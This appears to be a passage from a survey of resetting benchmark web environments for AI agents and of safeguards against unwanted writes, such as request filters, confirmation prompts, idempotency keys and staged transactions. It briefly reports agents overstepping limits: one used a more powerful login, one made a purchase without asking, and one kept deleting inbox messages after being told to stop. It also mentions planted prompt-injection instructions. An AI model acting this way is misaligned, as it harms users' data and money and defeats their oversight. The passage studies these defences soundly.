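Sharing the server mainly saves memory. In a test with eight environments, the server software used 15.2 GiB in Docker, 13.6 GiB with copy-on-write but separate servers, and 3.2 GiB with one shared server. The agents and their browsers used about another 7 GiB in each case, so sharing the server cut total memory use roughly in half.

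CUA-Sandbox reset WebArena's GitLab site 5.5 times as fast as the conventional set-up, but WebArena's shop only 1.03 times as fast. Yan and colleagues explain that sharing helps most when most of the delay comes from starting the software.

Resetting only some of the data also saves time. In one WebArena task, a complete reset took 3.0 seconds, while restoring only the database took 1.9 seconds. However, restoring only the database may leave old caches and sessions in place.

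The paper's summary gives larger improvements: up to 6.2 times as many runs in the same time, 9.2 times less memory and 504 times less storage. These come from VisualWebArena figures that do not match the paper's detailed table, which gives factors of about 4.3, 1.7 and 390. The results for WebArena and OSWorld are consistent throughout the paper.

Agents also scored higher with CUA-Sandbox than with Docker in all 12 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The difference was usually between one and four percentage points, but one model's score on OSWorld rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. Random variation alone would probably have put Docker ahead in some of the pairings. Yan and colleagues counted environment errors that they couldn't resolve as failures, so slow or faulty Docker environments may have lowered some scores. Scores obtained with different reset methods may therefore not be comparable.

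The evidence for separation is weaker than the evidence for speed. The cart example illustrates the design and isn't a recorded run, and the task used to time the full reset only read data. The paper calls for tests with a wider range of writes.

The table below summarises the methods discussed so far:

| Method | What it restores | What it can miss | Measured speed or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena in Docker | Everything inside the container | Volumes, browser data, outside services | 9.0 s to launch a shop in one study, 12.3 s in another |
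| WebServ | Everything inside the container | Data outside the container | 1.8 s to launch a shop; more than 200 containers on one machine |
| OSWorld 2.0's websites | One identity's JSON state and uploaded files | Data stored elsewhere, such as files on the desktop | 31 websites, 108 tasks |
| BreakingWeb | One session's state object | Data outside that object | 7 websites, 1,038 runs per model |
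| CUA-Sandbox | The databases, files, caches and sessions on its list | Anything missing from the list | 3.0 s for a full reset in one task; tests with up to 16 environments |

### Applications that evaluators can't copy

Evaluators can't make a fresh copy of ServiceNow for each run, so WorkArena cleans up only the records that belong to the task. This takes far fewer resources than copying the platform, but it leaves side effects elsewhere, such as a change to a colleague's phone number.

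Evaluators could save a copy of every record the agent can change before a run and compare it with the live data afterwards. On a shared system, this comparison will also find other people's changes. Suppose an agent accidentally changes a phone number from 111 to 222, and a colleague notices and enters the correct number, 333. A program that restores the saved value would overwrite 333 with 111. The program should restore 111 only if the current value is still 222, and otherwise leave the conflict to a person.

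Giving each agent its own account, with access to as few records as possible, leaves fewer records to compare and clean up. The agent can also put a unique label, such as "run 417", in the description of every record it creates during a run. The cleanup program can then find a duplicate order as well as the requested one, provided the agent labelled both. Runs that change shared settings still have to happen one at a time.

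Live public websites give evaluators even less control. Yuan and colleagues built their own sites partly because live ones change their layout, block automated visitors and build up account histories that nobody can reproduce. Lu and colleagues didn't test WebServ on commercial sites at scale because the sites' terms of service restrict automated access.

Some tasks nevertheless require a live site. WebSP-Eval, a benchmark that uses live websites, has to manage the accounts and their starting states. If the task is to turn off personalised advertising, for example, the setting stays off after one success, so the next agent passes even if it does nothing. An agent that presses the switch without checking it first turns the advertising back on and fails. Before each run, the evaluator therefore has to turn the setting on, reload the page and confirm that the site saved the change.

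Restoring the setting doesn't restore the whole account. The site may have emailed the account's owner, added entries to a security log or changed its recommendations. It may also lock an account whose settings change 50 times in a day. Evaluators can spread the runs across several accounts, but the accounts' histories gradually diverge. The script that restores the setting can also fail when the site changes its layout, so the evaluator needs to check the starting state before each run.

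### A verified reset

Casheekar and Tangirala's replay showed that a reset can prevent one run from affecting the next if the evaluator first settles pending work and then checks the restored value. For a complete web application, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Stop the run.** Stop the agent, close its tabs and block further requests under its identity. Scripts in an open page can keep sending requests after the model has stopped.
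2. **Finish or cancel pending work.** Check the application's queues, scheduled jobs and outgoing messages. If something can't be settled within a set time, take the environment out of use.
3. **Save the result.** Copy the final state for the verifier before clearing anything.
4. **Restore every layer.** Return the database, files, search index, caches, server sessions and queues to the same reference version. Open a new browser context and clear the records of any stubs.
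5. **Check that the application works.** Log in, open the pages the task needs and then remove the test login, because logging in creates a session.
6. **Compare with the reference state.** If there is any difference beyond those expected, repeat the reset or replace the environment.
7. **Start the next run.** Only now give the new agent access, under a new identity.

For the second step, it isn't enough to check that the browser has no open requests. WebServ, for example, normally waits until a page has had no open requests for a short time, such as half a second, before it shows the agent the new page. This ensures that search results have loaded, but a job can still be waiting in the server's queue. Similarly, a successful response in the fifth step shows that the shop is running, but not that it has the right data.

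For the comparison in the sixth step, let s_ref be the reference state, s_new the restored state and A the set of differences that the evaluator allows, such as new timestamps. The reset succeeded if

Δ(s_ref, s_new) ⊆ A

where Δ lists all differences between the two states. An evaluator could simply count the rows in each database table, but the count would stay the same if an earlier agent had changed the price of a lamp from 20.00 to 22.00. A checksum, a short value calculated from a table's full contents, would almost certainly reveal the change. The evaluator has to leave out the allowed timestamps before calculating it.

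Checking a reset by reading several gigabytes after every run may take longer than the reset itself. With copy-on-write, the evaluator can avoid most of this reading by confirming that the new branch contains no changes and that the shared version is still the original. Caches, sessions and queues still need separate checks because the system restores them differently.

Evaluators can also test the procedure by adding a marked row to the database, a file to the upload folder, an entry to the cache and a job due in two minutes, then running the reset. If the marked row returns three minutes later, a job that the reset did not remove may have written it again.

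## How can an unwanted write on a live application be stopped or undone?

Evaluators can reset a test copy, but resetting a live application would also erase other people's changes. If a shop restored its database to 9:00 to remove an order an agent placed by mistake at 9:05, it would also lose every order customers had placed since 9:00. Developers and operators (the people or companies that run agents) therefore have to stop an unwanted write before it reaches the server, control it while the application processes it, or repair the damage afterwards.

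### Read-only access

The simplest protection is an account that can read data but not change it. The server checks the account's rights on every request, so the limit applies whether the agent clicks a button, sends a request from a terminal or runs a script. Read-only access is enough for an agent that only summarises support tickets, but it doesn't protect the data if the agent finds a more powerful login, as the PocketOS agent did.

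Such an account can still cause the small writes that come with reading, like marking a ticket as read. Its limits also don't protect localStorage, which the server doesn't control.

Many sites don't offer read-only accounts. For example, a customer who can log in to a shop can usually place an order. The browser can restrict writes instead. Meng, Feng and colleagues (*ceLLMate*, 2025) describe a system from Google that gives an agent either read-only or read-write access to each origin. They consider this too coarse, because an agent often needs permission for only one kind of write on a site.

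### Filtering requests

An operator can also put a filter between the browser and the server. The simplest version lets GET requests through and blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. It makes mistakes in both directions:

| Case | What the simple filter does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A link that deletes a record or logs the user out (GET) | Lets it through | List the address as a write |
| A search sent by POST | Blocks it | List the address as a read |
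| One address for reads and writes, with the operation named in the request's body | Blocks both | Inspect the body |
| A login form (POST) | Blocks it, so the agent can't start | Log in first, then switch on the filter |
| An open socket connection | Lets it open, then misses the messages | Block the connection, which disables live features |
| A script that clears localStorage | Nothing, because the script sends no request | Protect browser storage separately |

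A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so the page and the server can exchange messages at any time. The browser usually opens it with a GET request, but the messages that follow are not HTTP requests. A shared document editor may send every edit this way, so an agent could delete a page of text without the filter detecting a write.

To handle these cases, a filter needs a description of what each request does. Meng and colleagues propose that websites publish this information in an agent sitemap, a list that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that checks the agent's requests against a policy based on this list. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the necessary permissions from a prepared set, and the user confirms them. A permission can include a condition, such as a limit of $50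 on an order.

Such a condition can be hard to enforce. An agent with a $50 limit could place two orders of $49 each, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one order. The total may appear only on the checkout page, which closes before the browser sends the order, so the extension has to store it. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be too low. A small program therefore delays the agent until the page has updated.

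In a test on GitLab, ceLLMate's policy allowed reading and writing comments on issues (reported problems). The extension blocked all 12 scripts that tried forbidden actions, such as deleting a project. It would not have blocked an unrequested comment, because the policy allowed comments. The extension made a series of page visits take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap.

The models chose the right permissions in at least 94% of tasks in each category. In one failure, the task was to add a sofa to a wishlist, but the model chose the permission to add it to the shopping cart.

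ceLLMate depends heavily on the sitemap. The researchers wrote the GitLab one by hand, with 51 entries. If a site's sitemap is missing or wrong, the agent is no safer than it would be without the extension. Meng and colleagues have no general solution for WebSockets, whose messages often use formats specific to one application. They also assume that the agent stays within the page, so requests from a terminal bypass the extension.

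*ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark on live websites, uses a narrower filter that doesn't require the site's help. For each task, a person first completes the steps and identifies the final request, such as the one that submits a job application. When an agent sends a matching request, the software blocks it and saves its contents for scoring. All other requests go through, so the agent can use the real site without submitting the application.

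ClawBench's filter blocks requests that match a saved pattern, so it works only if one known request causes all the harm. ClawBench therefore leaves out tasks that involve several irreversible writes along the way or change account settings in ways the filter can't contain. The filter also wouldn't stop an agent from making an unexpected write, such as subscribing to a newsletter, because that request wouldn't match the pattern.

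### Classifying an action by its effect

A safeguard can also judge an action by what it might do. INTACT, the system in Iqbal's October 2026 paper, labels each page element with up to 13 effects that using it can have. It derives the labels from the rules of HTML (the language of web pages), without help from the site. The labels fall into three categories, based on whether the effect can be reversed:

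| Category | Effects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local change | Selecting an option, changing the page's content or style, writing to browser storage | Software can restore the earlier state if it has a copy |
| External effect | Sending a request, fetching a resource, handing control to another program | Nobody can take back what has left the browser |
| Undetermined | Submitting a form, following a link, running a script, sending a message between page windows, loading or changing an embedded page | The label doesn't show how far the effect reaches |

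Running a script is undetermined because the label shows only that code will run. A script may close a dialog or delete a customer's account, and many scripts do different things depending on the data they receive. Scripts can also load code that the labelling program hasn't seen. Any request a script sends counts as a separate, external effect.

Changes to local state can also do harm. Without a saved copy, nobody can restore an entry that an agent deleted from localStorage, and restoring it can't undo what other tabs did in response to the deletion.

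Iqbal had INTACT plan 1,091 ordinary tasks on real webpages without carrying them out. Of the 3,466 planned steps, 6.9% had only local effects, 48.1% had external effects and 45.0% were undetermined. An agent that asked the user before every step except those with only local effects would therefore interrupt at about 93% of steps. At least 666 of the undetermined steps only read something, but even without those the user would face more than two questions per task on average.

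INTACT instead asks the user only before acting on elements that a third party, such as an advertiser, created or changed. Under this rule, it would not need to ask in 979 of the 1,091 tasks. This suits its main purpose of stopping other parties' content from manipulating the agent. Planted instructions got through in 73.1% of tests with an ordinary planner and 12.8% with INTACT, where they only led to a request for the user's consent.

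However, the rule offers little protection against accidents. INTACT would have carried out about 90% of the planned steps without asking because they used the site's own elements, which included controls such as "Place order" and "Delete". INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal describes the three categories as a qualitative assessment and did not test whether software could restore the changes labelled as local.

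INTACT's labels don't show whether a request is a purchase, but a language model can try to judge this from a description of the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) tested a classifier for tools, the functions that agents call in other software. The classifier sorted 120 tools by their effects, such as spending, sending or deleting, using only their descriptions. If a user had banned one kind of action, the classifier would have failed to block 14% of the tools that perform it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Many of the tools were ambiguous, so the error rate in everyday use may be lower.

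### Asking the user

If software can't determine whether a write is wanted, it can ask the user. Browser agents commonly do this before the last step of a task. *Morae* (2025) reproduces one agent's instructions, which require confirmation before the agent submits a purchase, deletes something or sends a message, but not before it adds items to a cart. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, also asked users before it placed an order, according to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025).

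These instructions don't guarantee that the agent will ask. Iqbal cites a 2025 test of Perplexity's browser Comet in which the agent had to buy an Apple Watch from a fake shop. In some runs, it entered the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Ting Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Software outside the model can enforce confirmation more reliably by holding the request until the user answers.

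Even then, users may approve actions they never asked for. In Ting Yan's study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant during a day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the user's requests, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model decided which actions needed approval, and it selected all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules beforehand to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action:

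| | Approve every action | Model selects | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones and let 94% of the necessary ones through. That is a substantial benefit for about eight seconds per action. But 12 of the participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

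Setting rules in advance didn't help much, because 81% of the rules required the assistant to ask for approval. Participants who set rules then approved more unrequested actions than those in the other groups. The rules may not have caused this difference, because some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, and their own rules affected which actions they had to decide on.

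An approval doesn't prove that the user overlooked the problem. The questions described each action in plain language, and some unrequested actions looked useful. For example, 30 of 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Participants also risked nothing in a simulation. People may be more careful with their own files, or less careful after months of similar questions.

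There is some evidence for the second possibility. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran without individual approval, often because the user had turned off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. The study covers only reported problems, so it doesn't count cases where a prompt prevented one.

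Supervising the agent while it works can also help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants watched agents use pages with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to be caught by these designs when supervising an agent, often because they stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, eight participants had to switch between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the page changed so fast.

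The content of an approval prompt also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. For a web agent, "Allow click on button 1582?" would be just as unhelpful. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) argues that the prompt must describe the action that will actually happen, because the user sees the action only through the prompt. If the model writes the description, it may leave out the mistake the user needs to catch. For example, the model may describe an order for one lamp when the form contains 11. A prompt generated from the request that the form will send would show 11.

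### Idempotency keys

Asking a user to confirm a payment can't stop the software from sending it again if the service's reply is lost. An idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a request is resent, lets the service recognise the repeat. These keys greatly reduced duplicates in Jiapeng Li's tests.

Suppose an agent has to pay October's rent of 800:

1. The agent's software creates the key `rent-2026-10` and sends it with the payment request.
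2. The payment service finds no earlier request with this key. It makes the payment and stores the key together with its reply.
3. The reply gets lost on the way back.
4. The software sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the stored reply without making a second payment.

The landlord receives 800. Without the key, the total would be 1,600.

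The service has to record the key and the payment in a single database operation. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a payment without a key, and the next attempt would pay the rent again. If two copies of the request arrive at the same time, the service must let only one claim the key.

The key should identify the intended payment, not the attempt. Software that builds the key from the bill and the month will produce `rent-2026-10` again after a restart. A random key is safe only if the software saves it before the first attempt. The service also has to store keys long enough to recognize late retries. If it deletes them after a day and the agent resumes after a weekend, the agent may pay again.

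A key doesn't check whether the payment is correct. If the agent enters 8,000 instead of 800, the key only prevents it from paying the wrong amount more than once.

### Staged effects in Cordon

Another approach is to collect an agent's changes and carry them out only after checking them together. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that does this for agents that call tools and change files. Cordon treats the whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that the system either commits (makes final) or aborts:

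1. Each tool call passes through Cordon before it takes effect.
2. Cordon makes changes to files in a private copy, called shadow state. The agent sees its changes there, but the real files stay the same.
3. Messages and requests to other services wait in a list called the effect outbox. Each entry includes its destination, its content, the earlier results it depends on and an idempotency key.
4. Before committing, Cordon checks all the changes together and asks the user where approval is necessary.
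5. If the transaction passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and sends the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels the messages.

For a transaction T, the rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon may commit a transaction only if all of it respects the current limits (C), its external effects (E) are still pending, and its local writes (W) and deletions (D) can still be reversed. The limits come from the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.

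Checking all of a transaction's changes together can catch problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder it had permission to change. The command looked routine, but the private copy showed that it would delete more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon aborted the transaction.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks, each with a planned violation. An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of these effects before they happened, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch, so this result doesn't show how often Cordon would catch mistakes in everyday use.

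The cost depended on what happened to the risky steps:

| Setting | Mean time per task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | – |
| User approves all risky steps | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| User approves some and rejects others | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| User rejects all risky steps | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

These times include the wait for approval. Rejection saved time because the agent stopped earlier. Agents were about as successful with Cordon as without it on ordinary tasks from two benchmarks.

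Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Programmers commonly undo changes by resetting the project's files with git and deleting any new ones, but this method let the agent continue correctly in only 12 of 15 trials because it didn't restore file permissions.

Cordon's guarantees cover only the changes it can detect and hold back. A web agent that presses "Place order" changes the shop's database directly, and Cordon can't make a private copy of a database that belongs to someone else. It could hold the request in the outbox, but then the agent wouldn't receive the order number it may need for the next step. Some websites provide their own staging, such as email drafts, shopping carts and previews of bulk changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose such reversible options whenever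 the task permits.

Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it. If the system crashes while sending, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it records the outcome as uncertain so that someone can investigate.

### Version history, soft deletion and compensation

Some applications keep enough information to reverse a change. With version history, each edit creates a new version and leaves the old ones available. If an agent spoils a product description, the owner can restore the version from before the agent's edit, although this also removes any corrections colleagues have made since.

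With soft deletion, the application marks a record as deleted and hides it instead of erasing it. Removing the mark restores the record. Many applications present this as a recycle bin and erase its contents after a set period. The hidden record can also cause problems. For example, if an agent deletes the user "alice", the application may refuse to create a new user with that name because the hidden record still has it.

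When there is no earlier version to restore, the application can make a new change that counteracts the unwanted one. This is called a compensating action. A saga is a series of steps in which each step has a compensating action of its own. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and T₃, with compensating actions C₁, C₂ and C₃, the application reverses the completed series by running

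C₃, C₂, C₁

If T₃ fails without taking effect, only C₂ and C₁ are necessary.

In an invented example, a shop has five lamps and an agent orders one by mistake. The shop creates an order (T₁), reduces the stock count from 5 to 4 (T₂) and emails a confirmation (T₃). Before anyone notices, another customer buys a lamp, which brings the count down to 3.

| Part | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
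| Confirmation email | Send a second email with a correction | The recipient has both emails |
| Stock count | Add 1, so that 3 becomes 4 | Customers may have seen a count that was too low |
| Order | Mark it as cancelled | A cancelled order in the customer's history |

Restoring the old stock count of 5 would wrongly put a lamp already sold to the other customer back on sale. Adding 1 to the current count preserves that sale. However, repeating this step after a lost reply would bring the count back to 5, so compensating actions need idempotency keys too.

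The stock count is correct again only if the lamp is still on the shelf. If the warehouse has already shipped it, the shop has to wait for the return before adding it back to the stock. The email can't be unsent, and the recipient may already have acted on it, for example by cancelling an order elsewhere. The shop could reduce this risk by waiting ten minutes before sending confirmations, so that a cancellation in that time would remove the email from the queue.

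*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agent's task so that the system must roll back or compensate for the task's effects if it doesn't meet its conditions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep data over long periods, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. The survey recommends linking every external effect to the records that led to it, so that if a record turns out to be wrong, the operator can find all the orders and messages that depended on it.

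### Who can add each safeguard

The operator can set up some of these safeguards alone, but others need support from the application:

| Safeguard | What the operator can do alone | What the application has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Restrict the agent's browser | Read-only accounts |
| Request filter | Block certain methods or known addresses | A reliable list of what its requests do |
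| Effect classification | Label elements using general web rules | The meaning of each request |
| Confirmation | Hold a request and ask the user | Nothing, though a clear preview helps |
| Idempotency keys | Use the same key for every attempt | Recognition and storage of keys |
| Staging | Hold back file changes and outgoing requests | Drafts or previews for data on the server |
| Version history and soft deletion | Save a copy of a record before changing it | Both features |
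| Compensation | Use the site's cancel and refund functions | These functions, and corrections to its internal data |

An operator can combine several of these measures even if a site offers no special support. A filter can hold every request that may write and show the user its actual contents. Before releasing a request, the software can save a copy of the affected record and log the request. The user then has a chance to stop a mistaken order, and the saved copy and log can help repair one that gets through.
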